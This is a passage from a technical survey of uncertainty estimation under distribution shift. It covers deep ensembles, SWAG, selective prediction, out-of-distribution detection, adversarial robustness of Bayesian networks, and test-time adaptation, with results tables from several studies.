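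The image models were trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested on pictures with 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths. The advert dataset has 37 million records of online adverts from the company Criteo, and the task is to predict whether a user will click. Its shifted versions replace some categorical entries with random ones, which imitates categories that appear and disappear over time. The table gives medians over the shifted versions of each dataset, and lower is better throughout.

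| Method | CIFAR-10: Brier | CIFAR-10: ECE | ImageNet: Brier | ImageNet: ECE | Adverts: Brier | Adverts: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.733 | 0.102 | 0.385 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.726 | 0.072 | 0.391 | 0.113 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.754 | 0.043 | 0.373 | 0.085 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.416 | 0.136 | 0.723 | 0.071 | 0.379 | 0.100 |
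| Mean-field inference | 0.363 | 0.064 | not run | not run | 0.512 | 0.254 |
| Last-layer mean-field | 0.431 | 0.135 | 0.766 | 0.106 | 0.396 | 0.127 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.667 | 0.032 | 0.366 | 0.100 |

(These Brier scores must be sums over the classes, without the division by K. With ten classes, the divided score cannot exceed 0.2.)

The deep ensemble had the best Brier score on all three datasets, and its calibration advantage on images was largest under strong distortion. On the worst quarter of the distorted CIFAR-10 sets, ECE was at least 0.288 for the ordinary network, 0.180 for temperature scaling, and 0.110 for the ensemble. Temperature scaling had done very well on in-distribution data.

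The advert results are weaker than the ranking suggests. About a quarter of the records are clicks, so always predicting a 0.25 probability of a click, whatever the input, would give a Brier score of about 0.375. The ensemble's 0.366 is barely better, and the ordinary network's 0.385 is worse.

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one network, so Ovadia and colleagues tested whether size alone explained why ensembles performed best. They doubled the number of filters in each layer of the CIFAR-10 network, and the wider network was no more accurate or better calibrated under medium to strong shift. However, doubling the filters only roughly quadruples the weights, so the wider network was still less than half the size of the ensemble.

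Ovadia and colleagues trained models on newsgroup posts from ten topics and tested them on posts from ten others, for which no available label is right. Only the ensemble consistently had higher entropy on the unfamiliar topics than on the familiar ones. This is evidently because separately trained networks respond to unfamiliar text in different ways, which makes their average less confident. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks, although Ovadia and colleagues tried as many as 50.

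The ensemble was not the best method on every dataset. On rotated and displaced handwritten digits, mean-field inference was best by a wide margin, although it had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits and failed to train properly on the adverts. Even the ensemble was unreliable in a test on DNA sequences that mixed known classes of bacteria with new ones, where fewer than 65% of its predictions with at least 0.9 confidence were correct.

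### Shifts from real applications

A deployed classifier may never receive inputs that resemble artificial distortions, so Seligmann and colleagues ran a newer set of methods on six of the WILDS datasets. Four contain images: animals photographed by wildlife cameras at new sites, satellite views of land use in later years, microscope pictures of cells from new experimental batches, and satellite views used to estimate the wealth of areas in Africa. The other two contain text: CivilComments and a set of Amazon reviews by people who do not appear in the training data. Every network except the one for wealth started from pretrained weights. Besides single networks and deep ensembles, Seligmann and colleagues tested ensembles of approximate posteriors, such as MultiSWAG.

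On the three image classification tasks, ensembles of every kind were generally more accurate and better calibrated than single-solution methods, although single-network SWAG and dropout came close to a plain deep ensemble on the wildlife photographs. Using SWAG or dropout to sample around each ensemble member helped only a little. On wildlife and land use, the ensembles were competitive with the best entries on the public WILDS leaderboard, which includes methods designed for distribution shift. On the wealth task, the deep ensemble's predictions had a correlation of 0.52 with the true values in the harder of the urban and rural settings. The best leaderboard entry had 0.53, but the differences on this task were within the noise.

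Seligmann and colleagues also asked whether a badly calibrated model was too confident or not confident enough. Ordinary ECE can't show this, because it takes the absolute value of the gap in each bucket. They dropped the absolute value:

$$\mathrm{sECE}=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{|B_s|}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_s)-\mathrm{conf}(B_s)\bigr).$$

The sum reduces to overall accuracy minus mean confidence, so a negative value means overconfidence. Averaging raises this value almost automatically. An ensemble is never more confident than its members are on average, because the highest probability in the averaged prediction can't exceed the mean of the members' highest probabilities. The ensemble is also usually more accurate.

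Averaging the members' predictions helps when the members are overconfident and can do harm when they are not. On moderately corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, a single network had 80.5% accuracy and was overconfident by 12.8 points, while a deep ensemble had 83.8% accuracy and was overconfident by 2.7 points. MultiSWAG was about as accurate as the deep ensemble, at 83.9%, but was underconfident by 11.7 points. On clean pictures, its calibration error was 9.9 points, more than twice the single network's 4.5. MultiSWAG's probabilities were still much better than the single network's on the corrupted pictures, with a negative log-likelihood of 0.556 against 0.863. But a user who took its confidence scores literally would send far too many correct answers for checking.

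On the tumour patches of Camelyon17, accuracy drops by 23 points at a new hospital. Seligmann and colleagues left this dataset out of the main comparison because they traced most of the drop to batch normalisation, whose stored training statistics don't suit the new hospital's slides. When they used the statistics of the current batch of test images instead, the gap between ID and OOD accuracy disappeared. This fix is unrelated to Bayesian averaging and needs several images at once, presumably from the same source, which is easy to arrange in a pathology laboratory but harder elsewhere.

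### Fine-tuned language models

For the two text tasks, Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact language model. Ensembles were no more accurate than their members and rarely better calibrated, even though calibration had room to improve. On the CivilComments group with the lowest accuracy, the ordinary network's mean confidence exceeded its accuracy by 31.6 percentage points.

They suspect that the members, which all start from the same pretrained weights, stay within one basin and so make nearly identical predictions. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the image classifiers in the same study also started from a shared pretrained network, with only the last layer initialised differently, and their ensembles improved a great deal. A shorter training run does not explain the difference either, since the wildlife network received about 97,000 updates and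 the CivilComments network about 84,000. Something about the architecture or the task must also contribute, and a study with one language model can't separate the two. Ensembles whose members start from separately pretrained models would be a useful test of the shared-basin explanation.

The most accurate methods on text were mean-field variational inference on the last layer and a related low-rank method. Seligmann and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. Weaker weight decay made the ordinary network more accurate on CivilComments, but not as accurate as the variational method. Restricting dropout and SWAG to the last layer did not make them match it on the Amazon reviews. Another mean-field method, which fits the same kind of Gaussian with a different optimiser, did markedly worse. The advantage may therefore come more from how the last-layer variational method trains than from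 averaging at test time. That method's confidence was also no more trustworthy than the ordinary network's, and on the Amazon reviews it was considerably more overconfident.

### Sleep recordings from other laboratories

Sørensen and colleagues tested nine approximations on a task with several natural shifts. The task is to label each four-second window of electrical recordings from a rodent's brain and muscles as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. The training data were 169 day-long recordings of ordinary laboratory mice, with about 3.5 million labelled windows, and the ID test set was 36 recordings of other mice from the same source.

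One of the five shifted cohorts contained 28 recordings of mice with narcolepsy. The other four came from outside laboratories: two cohorts of ordinary mice (four and six recordings), one of mutant mice (four) and one of rats (eight). The outside recordings also had a different kind of brain signal in one of the three input channels, and other people had labelled them.

Sørensen and colleagues used two architectures with about a million weights each. U-Sleep is a convolutional network adapted from human sleep scoring, and CNN-GRU adds a recurrent layer that tracks the signal over time. They chose each method's settings using ID validation data and gave each ensemble ten members. Among the nine methods, stochastic weight averaging (SWA) uses only the centre of the SWAG Gaussian, so it produces a single network. Variational gradient descent (VGD) learns the centre of a Gaussian whose width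 is fixed in advance.

The main score is macro F1. For each sleep stage, F1 combines precision (the share of windows assigned to that stage that are correct) and recall (the share of windows truly in that stage that the classifier identifies). Macro F1 is the unweighted average over the three stages, so a rare stage counts as much as a common one. In the table, F1 is in percent, LPD is log predictive density (higher is better), and the OOD figures are averages over the five cohorts.

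| Method | U-Sleep: ID F1 | U-Sleep: OOD F1 | U-Sleep: OOD LPD | CNN-GRU: ID F1 | CNN-GRU: OOD F1 | CNN-GRU: OOD LPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP (one network) | 89.7 | 76.0 | −0.481 | 90.5 | 77.1 | −0.423 |
| Temperature scaling | 89.7 | 76.0 | −0.460 | 90.5 | 77.1 | −0.396 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 89.7 | 76.0 | −0.481 | 90.5 | 77.1 | −0.423 |
| SWA | 91.5 | 78.0 | −0.435 | 91.7 | 77.2 | −0.396 |
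| SWAG | 91.7 | 79.2 | −0.376 | 91.8 | 78.8 | −0.361 |
| VGD | 90.6 | 75.2 | −0.473 | 91.5 | 79.2 | −0.356 |
| Mean-field inference | 90.5 | 79.6 | −0.415 | 90.8 | 77.4 | −0.390 |
| SGLD | 91.7 | 80.6 | −0.362 | 91.2 | 78.7 | −0.375 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.7 | 82.1 | −0.299 | 91.3 | 79.7 | −0.347 |
| MultiSWA | 91.9 | 82.2 | −0.315 | 91.9 | 77.7 | −0.382 |
| MultiSWAG | 91.9 | 82.5 | −0.311 | 91.9 | 78.9 | −0.352 |

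On in-distribution data, the best methods gained 2.2 points of macro F1 with U-Sleep and 1.4 with CNN-GRU. On the shifted cohorts, the best gains were 6.5 points (76.0 to 82.5) and 2.6 points (77.1 to 79.7). With U-Sleep, the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct stage (the exponentiated log predictive density) rose from 0.62 for one network to 0.74 for the deep ensemble. With CNN-GRU, it rose from 0.66 to 0.71.

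SWA averages weights and then predicts with one network, so its gains don't come from averaging predictions. With U-Sleep, it accounts for 1.8 of the 2.2 points gained ID but only 2.0 of the 6.5 gained under shift. With CNN-GRU, it accounts for 1.2 of the 1.4 points gained ID but only 0.1 of the 2.6 gained under shift. Most of the OOD gain therefore came from averaging predictions, while the ID gain came largely from finding a better single network.

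Last-layer Laplace changed none of these figures, probably because the training set is so large. With 3.5 million labelled windows, the data determine the few weights of a three-output last layer so precisely that the Gaussian around them is too narrow to affect the predictions. The real uncertainty is in the features computed by the lower layers, which this method holds fixed. Temperature scaling also did little, so the other methods' gains can't come merely from lowering confidence in every prediction.

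The U-Sleep gain probably overstates what a typical user would get. Its ordinary networks varied a great deal between training runs, with a 95% interval of 4.4 points either side of the mean OOD score, so part of the ensemble's benefit is protection against a bad run. With CNN-GRU, the deep ensemble lowered the OOD calibration error only from 7.1% to 6.6%. Sørensen and colleagues warn that the ensembles' narrow intervals probably understate the variation, because they drew all the ensembles from the same 20 trained networks. The average also gives a cohort of four recordings the same weight as one of 28.

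Spindle, an older specialised system, also did well. It combines a convolutional network with a statistical model of how sleep stages follow one another. Retrained on the same mice, it reached an OOD macro F1 of 79.6, within a tenth of a point of the best CNN-GRU result. Its probabilities were much worse, with a log predictive density of −0.676. Four of the five shifted cohorts come from the work that introduced Spindle, which may have favoured its design.

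### What the uncertainty is good for

Better probabilities should also help a user decide which predictions to check. Sørensen and colleagues used the entropy of the averaged prediction to do this in four tasks, with mixed results.

In selective prediction, the classifier leaves its most uncertain cases to a person. The score is the error rate of the windows that remain after discarding those with the highest entropy, averaged over every possible cut-off. Lower is better, and discarding windows at random would give the ordinary error rate, about 0.15 for a single U-Sleep network. Discarding by entropy gave 0.054 for the single network and 0.026 for MultiSWAG. Part of this difference comes from MultiSWAG's lower error rate, about 0.11. Its entropy also ranks the errors better, since its score is 23% of its error rate, compared with about 36% for the single network. With CNN-GRU, the deep ensemble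 improved the score from 0.055 to 0.036, while MultiSWA left it at 0.055 and SWA made it worse, at 0.064.

Sørensen and colleagues used each recording's mean entropy to detect whole recordings from a shifted cohort. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen shifted recording has higher mean entropy than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance. The best averaging methods raised it from 0.72 to 0.83 with U-Sleep and from 0.75 to 0.85 with CNN-GRU. The specialised systems Spindle and Somnotate did better, at 0.88 and 0.86, although both had poor probabilities under shift. A model can evidently be far too confident on all recordings and still be slightly less confident on unfamiliar ones.

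Detecting windows with signal artifacts was harder. The single U-Sleep network scored 0.44, below chance, so it tended to be more confident when the signal was faulty. SGLD, the best averaging method for U-Sleep on this task, raised the score to 0.66, while MultiSWAG, the best U-Sleep method for selective prediction, reached only 0.56. With CNN-GRU, MultiSWA scored 0.71.

Averaging did not help identify the windows on which two human scorers disagreed. Every method scored between 0.71 and 0.77, and several did no better than a single network. This makes sense if scorers disagree mainly because a window is ambiguous, since ambiguity is aleatoric uncertainty and averaging mostly helps capture epistemic uncertainty. Splitting the entropy into these two parts gave partial support for this explanation. For the U-Sleep deep ensemble, the aleatoric part alone scored 0.80 and the epistemic part 0.69,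 but Sørensen and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the aleatoric part across methods.

### Would a better single network do as well?

All these comparisons set an ensemble against the network from which it was built, and the ensemble usually does better on ID data too. That leaves open whether averaging gives any special protection against shift. Across ordinary networks, those with higher ID accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy as well. Effective robustness is the part of a model's OOD performance that this relation doesn't explain:

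$$\mathrm{ER}(f)=\mathrm{OOD}(f)-\beta\bigl(\mathrm{ID}(f)\bigr),$$

where β is a curve fitted to ordinary models that predicts OOD performance from ID performance. Suppose ordinary networks with 90% ID accuracy get 70% on shifted data, and those with 92% get 75%. An ensemble that improves from 90% to 92% on ID data and from 70% to 75% under shift has gained five points of OOD accuracy, but its effective robustness is zero. Any other method of reaching 92% would have done as much.

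Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, found this pattern in image classifiers. An ensemble's OOD performance was about what its ID performance would predict, and a single larger network could match it. The finding counts against the idea that disagreement among the members gives ensembles robustness that a single network can't have. It is consistent with the gains that Ovadia and colleagues or Seligmann and colleagues measured, because an ensemble still beats its own members under shift. If a larger network can match an ensemble, the choice between them depends on compute and convenience. Someone with a fixed architecture, for example, may find it easier to train it five times than to design and tune a larger one.

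The control experiment by Ovadia and colleagues is a weak test of this claim. Their wider network was no better under shift, which appears to conflict with the claim, but they tried only one increase in width on one small architecture, and the claim is about larger networks that match the ensemble's ID accuracy.

The sleep results challenge the idea that ID performance determines OOD performance, because methods with similar ID performance differed under shift. With U-Sleep, SWA and the deep ensemble had nearly the same ID performance, with macro F1 of 91.5 and 91.7 and log predictive densities of −0.141 and −0.142. Under shift, the ensemble was 4.1 points ahead in F1, and its log predictive density was −0.299, compared with −0.435 for SWA. With CNN-GRU, the ensemble was slightly worse than SWA on ID data but 2.5 points better under shift.

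These differences do not prove effective robustness. Their intervals are wide, and only the U-Sleep difference in log predictive density is clearly larger than its interval. Most of the methods also reach an ID macro F1 between 91 and 92, which may be near the limit that inconsistent human labels allow. If so, ID scores can't distinguish good models from better ones, so they can't predict much about performance under shift. Sørensen and colleagues tried wider networks while choosing their architectures and found no consistent improvement on ID validation data. They did not report how those networks performed on the shifted cohorts, which would settle the question for this task.

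### Choosing among the approximations

*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) studied whether sampling around each solution improves on averaging over separate training runs alone. According to Sørensen and colleagues, the extra sampling can improve out-of-distribution performance while reducing in-distribution performance.

The sleep study separates the effects of averaging and sampling, because MultiSWA only moves each ensemble member to the average of its later training weights, while MultiSWAG also samples around that point. With CNN-GRU, averaging lowered OOD macro F1 from 79.7 to 77.7, and sampling raised it to 78.9. With U-Sleep, averaging raised it from 82.1 to 82.2, and sampling raised it to 82.5. Sampling helped under shift in both cases, but with CNN-GRU it didn't make up for the loss from averaging. MultiSWAG had no ID penalty on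 either architecture, unlike the trade-off that Jordahn and colleagues reported.

The methods' rankings are also unstable in other ways. VGD had the second-best OOD macro F1 with CNN-GRU but the worst with U-Sleep, where it scored below a single network. Rankings also depend on how results are summarised. The deep ensemble had the best average log predictive density on the shifted cohorts with both architectures, but MultiSWAG had the best average rank across cohorts, 4.7 against the deep ensemble's 6.2. Seligmann and colleagues found that how well a method did as a single model often did not predict how well an ensemble of such models would do. On the wealth estimates, mean-field inference was among the best calibrated single models, but an ensemble of such models was the worst calibrated ensemble.

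These tables therefore give only broad guidance for choosing a method for a new task. Separate training runs are the safest choice for networks trained from scratch and for fine-tuned image classifiers. SWAG is a reasonable substitute when computing time allows only one run. It improved OOD macro F1 with both sleep architectures, by 3.2 and 1.7 points, and in the experiments of Seligmann and colleagues it took at most 1.5 times as long to train as an ordinary network. Finer comparisons between methods require testing them on data from the new setting.

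In a position paper, Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) argue that *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*. The comparisons described here give limited support to this claim about large models. The sleep networks have only about a million weights, and the one language model that Seligmann and colleagues tested is the case where ensembles failed. The Llama-2-7B experiments with low-rank adaptation are closer to current practice, but the clearest benefit they showed was in calibration.

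## Acting on uncertainty at test time

A deployed system can use its uncertainty estimates to defer doubtful cases, flag inputs that look unfamiliar, or adjust its weights to suit the inputs it receives.

### Answering some cases and deferring the rest

In selective prediction, a classifier answers when its confidence is above a threshold and defers the rest. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) lists three ways to handle a deferred case: run a bigger model, ask a human expert, or have the controller take a conservative action. All three usually cost more than an automatic answer, so the share of deferred cases largely determines the operating cost.

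Let g(x) be 1 if the system answers input x and 0 if it defers, and let ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among them:

$$\text{coverage}=\mathbb{E}[g(x)],\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell\, g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]} .$$

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes selective classification as either maximising coverage subject to a maximum acceptable risk, or minimising risk subject to a minimum acceptable coverage. For example, a clinic whose doctors can review only a fifth of its scans has to set its minimum coverage at 80% or more.

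The table below lists ten invented cases from the training distribution and ten invented cases after a shift, with each set sorted by confidence. The risk columns give, for each row, the error rate if the system answers that case and all those above it.

| Rank | ID confidence | ID answer | ID risk | Shifted confidence | Shifted answer | Shifted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 0% | 0.98 | right | 0% |
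| 2 | 0.97 | right | 0% | 0.96 | wrong | 50% |
| 3 | 0.95 | right | 0% | 0.94 | right | 33% |
| 4 | 0.93 | right | 0% | 0.91 | right | 25% |
| 5 | 0.90 | right | 0% | 0.88 | wrong | 40% |
| 6 | 0.86 | wrong | 17% | 0.83 | right | 33% |
| 7 | 0.82 | right | 14% | 0.76 | wrong | 43% |
| 8 | 0.74 | right | 12.5% | 0.68 | right | 37.5% |
| 9 | 0.63 | wrong | 22% | 0.61 | wrong | 44% |
| 10 | 0.55 | wrong | 30% | 0.52 | wrong | 50% |

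Suppose the operator wants at most 15% of the system's answers to be wrong. On the ID cases, a threshold of 0.70 meets this target with the highest coverage. The system answers eight cases and gets one wrong. After the shift, it answers seven cases at the same threshold and gets three wrong, an error rate of 43%. Mean confidence falls only from 0.83 to 0.81, while accuracy falls from 70% to 50%. To meet the target again, the system could answer only one case in ten.

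*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives a procedure for choosing a threshold that keeps the true selective risk below a target with a stated probability. The procedure needs far more than ten cases, because one error in eight is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true error rate as high as 47%. A larger sample reduces this uncertainty but does not protect against distribution shift, because the guarantee assumes that the sample and the later inputs come from the same distribution.

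Researchers use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all coverage levels, to compare confidence scores without fixing a threshold. The rejection score in the sleep study was a measure of this kind. In the example, the AURC is 0.096 before the shift and 0.356 after it. Deferring cases at random gives the ordinary error rate at every coverage level (*When should we trust the annotation?*, 2026), so the baselines are 0.30 and 0.50. Sorting by confidence removes 68% of the baseline risk before the shift but only 29% after it, so the shift worsened both the ranking and the accuracy.

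AURC values from different papers may not be comparable because papers may calculate the area differently. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points on the risk–coverage curve with straight lines and divides the area under them by the width of the coverage range, which runs from 1/n to 1, where n is the number of test predictions. With this convention, the two areas in the example would be 0.090 and 0.368.

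The measure also depends heavily on a few confident mistakes. The wrong answer at rank 2 accounts for 0.193 of the shifted area of 0.356, while the one at rank 10 accounts for 0.01. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) therefore proposes dividing the number of accepted errors by all cases, not only the answered ones. The resulting area is

$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=(1-\mathrm{AUROC}_f)\,a(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2 ,$$

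where a is accuracy and AUROC_f is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. In the example, AUROC_f falls from 0.90 to 0.72 and the area rises from 0.065 to 0.195.

An operator without labels for the new data cannot compute any of these risks, but can still monitor coverage. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) derives a bound on coverage that holds with high probability for ID data, and treats a violation as evidence of a shift. A fall from 80% to 70% could easily be chance in ten cases, but would be about eight standard deviations in 1,000. However, this check misses any shift that leaves confidence unchanged. For example, a network that relies entirely on the background is as confident about a cow on sand as about a camel on sand, so its coverage stays the same while its errors increase.

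The difficulty of selective classification also depends on the type of shift. On corrupted CIFAR images, *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) found it harder under noise than under other corruptions, regardless of the confidence score. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) still calls covariate shift an underexplored challenge for selective classification.

### When a Bayesian network recognises unfamiliar inputs

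Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs that are unlikely to come from the training distribution, whether or not the classifier would label them correctly. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) describes it as a weak form of selective classification. For example, a detector that flags every blurred image of a dog sends many correctly classified images for review. Flagging is still the right response to inputs that belong to no known class.

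D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that nothing in Bayes' rule ensures that sampled networks will disagree about unfamiliar inputs, although this expected disagreement is why Bayesian networks seem well suited to this task. Suppose that only two functions are possible and they give different outputs for every input. A little data is enough to identify the right one, and the posterior then has no epistemic uncertainty left, even far from the data. The cow example had a different result only because its two rules agreed on the training pictures and disagreed elsewhere.

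Uncertainty far from the data therefore has to come from the prior over functions. D'Angelo and Henning demonstrate this with Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions that allow exact Bayesian inference. A kernel k(x, x′) specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. The RBF kernel depends only on the distance between them:

$$k(x,x')=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2l^2}\right).$$

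With a single training point x₁ and noise variance s², the remaining variance at a new input x is

$$\sigma^2(x)=1-\frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{1+s^2}.$$

For s² = 0.1, the posterior variance is 0.09 at the training point, 0.67 at a distance of l and 0.98 at 2l. The prior variance is 1 everywhere and only nearby data reduce it, so high variance indicates an unfamiliar input. By contrast, a model that allows only straight lines through the origin is certain at x = 0, where all such lines agree, even if every training point is at x = 2.

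A Bayesian network with a suitable prior approaches a Gaussian process as its layers become wider, with a kernel that depends on the architecture. D'Angelo and Henning found that the kernel of standard ReLU networks lacks both useful properties of the RBF kernel. Its prior variance is not constant, and its values did not appear to depend on the distance between inputs. On a small two-dimensional problem, the resulting uncertainty did not follow the training data. Finite networks sampled with HMC behaved similarly, so better approximate inference would not solve the problem. Networks with cosine activations came much closer to the RBF behaviour, but D'Angelo and Henning expect the link between uncertainty and data density to weaken badly in high dimensions, such as the thousands in images.

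They also argue that good OOD detection can conflict with good generalisation. On data with a repeating pattern, a model with a prior restricted to periodic functions had a test error of 0.014, against 0.029 for one with an RBF kernel, although the error ranges overlapped. The periodic model remained confident far outside the training range because it assumed the pattern continued. That confidence is justified if the pattern does continue, but it means the model's uncertainty can't be used to detect that the inputs have changed.

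### Detection with small training sets and with ensembles

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) tested detection with little training data, where a prior should matter most. They trained networks on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and tried to distinguish new digits from images of clothing, foreign characters, Japanese script and letters. They used mean-field variational inference and drew 500 networks for each prediction. The table gives the AUROC for entropy, averaged over the four unfamiliar datasets.

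| Training digits | Accuracy: ordinary network | Accuracy: Bayesian network | AUROC: ordinary network | AUROC: Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84.2% | 92.6% | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 88.3% | 95.2% | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 5,000 | 97.0% | 97.9% | 0.79 | 0.96 |

The Bayesian network also classifies more accurately, which could explain part of its advantage in detection. But with 5,000 digits, the accuracies differ by less than a percentage point and the detection gap is still large. The comparison is with a single ordinary network, not an ensemble.

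On 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, with pretrained networks, the gain almost disappeared (0.91 against 0.90). Mutual information, the measure of disagreement that isolates epistemic uncertainty, reached only 0.69. Raina and Schmah attribute this failure to the prior, which was a single Gaussian per weight on CIFAR-10 and a more flexible mixture of two Gaussians on MNIST. That explanation fits D'Angelo and Henning's argument, but the architecture, pretraining and data also differed between the two experiments. The MNIST result doesn't refute the argument, since D'Angelo and Henning deny only that Bayesian inference guarantees good detection.

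A single network's detection score can also depend on luck. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained the same architecture on ImageNet five times, and all five networks had between 74.2% and 74.5% accuracy. They applied RankFeat, a detector that uses a network's internal features, and set it to accept 95% of ID pictures. Depending on the network, it also accepted between 46.6% and 84.7% of the pictures in a set of unfamiliar plants. Combining the features of four networks lowered the average from 63.1% to 40.9%. The drop was smaller, from 58.4% to 53.4%, for a detector that uses only the highest class probability.

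Here too, ensembles of separately trained networks detected out-of-distribution inputs better than ensembles of networks sampled at random around one trained solution. Fang and colleagues also compared three small networks (24 million weights in total) with one larger network (25.6 million). The small networks did better with most detectors, but the larger one was generally better with a detector based on gradients.

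### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Some researchers had reported that Bayesian networks resist such attacks or can detect them. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, re-examined these claims using HMC, Monte Carlo dropout and two forms of variational inference. Their attacker knows the whole model and can sample from its posterior. The simplest attack changes every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that most increases the loss L of the averaged prediction:

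$$\tilde x=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(\mathbb{E}[\hat y(x)],y)\bigr).$$

A stronger version, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes 40 smaller steps within the same limit. On MNIST, it reduced the accuracy of a small convolutional network from over 99% to less than 1% with each of the four Bayesian methods, and the accuracy of an ordinary network to 1.1%. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the Bayesian networks it attacked fell from about 94% to between 4% and 5%.

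Feng and colleagues traced the earlier positive results to programming errors. Some code applied the softmax function (which converts logits to probabilities) twice, and some produced zero gradients because of numerical overflow, so the attacks had no direction to follow. After corrections, the accuracy of one HMC network under attack fell from a reported 97.0% to 2.2%.

Feng and colleagues tested detection by mixing equal numbers of clean and attacked images and having the system reject the most uncertain ones first. The score is the accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. Random rejection scores 50%. They give 87.5% and 12.5% as the best and worst possible scores, but those figures come from treating the accuracy curve as a straight line. The exact limits are about 85% and 15%.

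Under the PGD attack on MNIST, dropout scored 25% and the two variational methods scored 35% and 39%, all worse than random rejection. They assigned higher confidence to the attacked images than to the clean ones, even though the attack targeted only accuracy. HMC scored 63%, and still scored 60% when the attack also targeted uncertainty. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, HMC scored below 50% under both attacks. Random noise of comparable size did almost no harm, so the weakness is specific to optimised changes.

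An attacker can defeat OOD detection in the same way. With digits as the familiar data and clothing as the unfamiliar data, all four methods scored about 84%, close to the maximum. After an attacker slightly altered the clothing pictures to lower the methods' uncertainty about them, HMC scored 47% and the others between 15% and 20%. The methods were now rejecting the digits and keeping the clothing. Uncertainty estimates can therefore help with accidental shifts but are no defence against an attacker with this much access.

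### Adapting to unlabelled test inputs

Deferring and flagging leave the classifier as it was. If many inputs arrive from the new distribution, a system could also learn from them, even without labels. In the standard Bayesian model this is impossible, because inputs without labels carry no information about the weights. Zhou and Levine (2021), in *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift*, add the assumption that most test inputs have one clear label, so a good network should give them predictions with low entropy. Their method, BACS, looks for weights w that maximise

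$$\log q(w)-\frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}H\bigl(p(y\mid\tilde x_j,w)\bigr).$$

Here q is an approximate posterior from training, x̃₁ to x̃ₘ are the test inputs, H is entropy and α sets the balance between the terms. The first term penalises weights that fit the training data badly, so the system no longer needs to store those data.

BACS trains ten networks separately and fits a diagonal SWAG Gaussian to the weights of each. It then adapts each network to the test inputs by minimising the entropy of its predictions, replaces the batch normalisation statistics with those of the test data, and averages the networks' predictions. Averaging matters because minimising entropy makes every network confident, so only disagreement between networks can still show uncertainty.

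The main comparison is with TENT, an earlier method that has no posterior term and minimises entropy by changing only the scale and shift parameters of the batch normalisation layers. The CIFAR-10 columns show results at the strongest corruption level, and the ImageNet columns show averages over all levels. NLL is the negative log-likelihood, and accuracy and ECE are in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: NLL | CIFAR-10: ECE | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: NLL | ImageNet: ECE |
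|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 59.9 | 1.89 | 24.9 | 41.8 | 3.13 | 6.4 |
| One network, TENT | 84.3 | 0.79 | 11.2 | 57.1 | 2.04 | 3.4 |
| Ensemble | 61.7 | 1.54 | 16.8 | 46.0 | 2.79 | 7.3 |
| Ensemble, new statistics only | 86.0 | 0.47 | 3.2 | 58.3 | 2.43 | 25.9 |
| Ensemble, TENT | 87.3 | 0.44 | 2.9 | 62.4 | 1.79 | 10.1 |
| BACS | 87.8 | 0.43 | 3.0 | 63.0 | 1.73 | 8.3 |

Most of the gain comes from the new batch normalisation statistics, which also closed the gap on the tumour patches of Camelyon17. They raise the ensemble's accuracy by 24 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 12 on corrupted ImageNet. BACS adds another 1.8 and 4.7 points, which puts it about half a point ahead of an ensemble of TENT networks on each. Its lead is larger on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of familiar objects, where BACS reaches 47.3% and the TENT ensemble 45.8%. BACS has the best log-likelihood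 in every comparison, but a single TENT network is better calibrated on corrupted ImageNet. When there is no shift, adaptation slightly lowers the ensemble's accuracy, from 96.07% to 95.98% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures.

Minimising entropy can reinforce errors. For a two-class network with logit z and probability p, the derivative of the entropy is

$$\frac{dH}{dz}=-z\,p(1-p).$$

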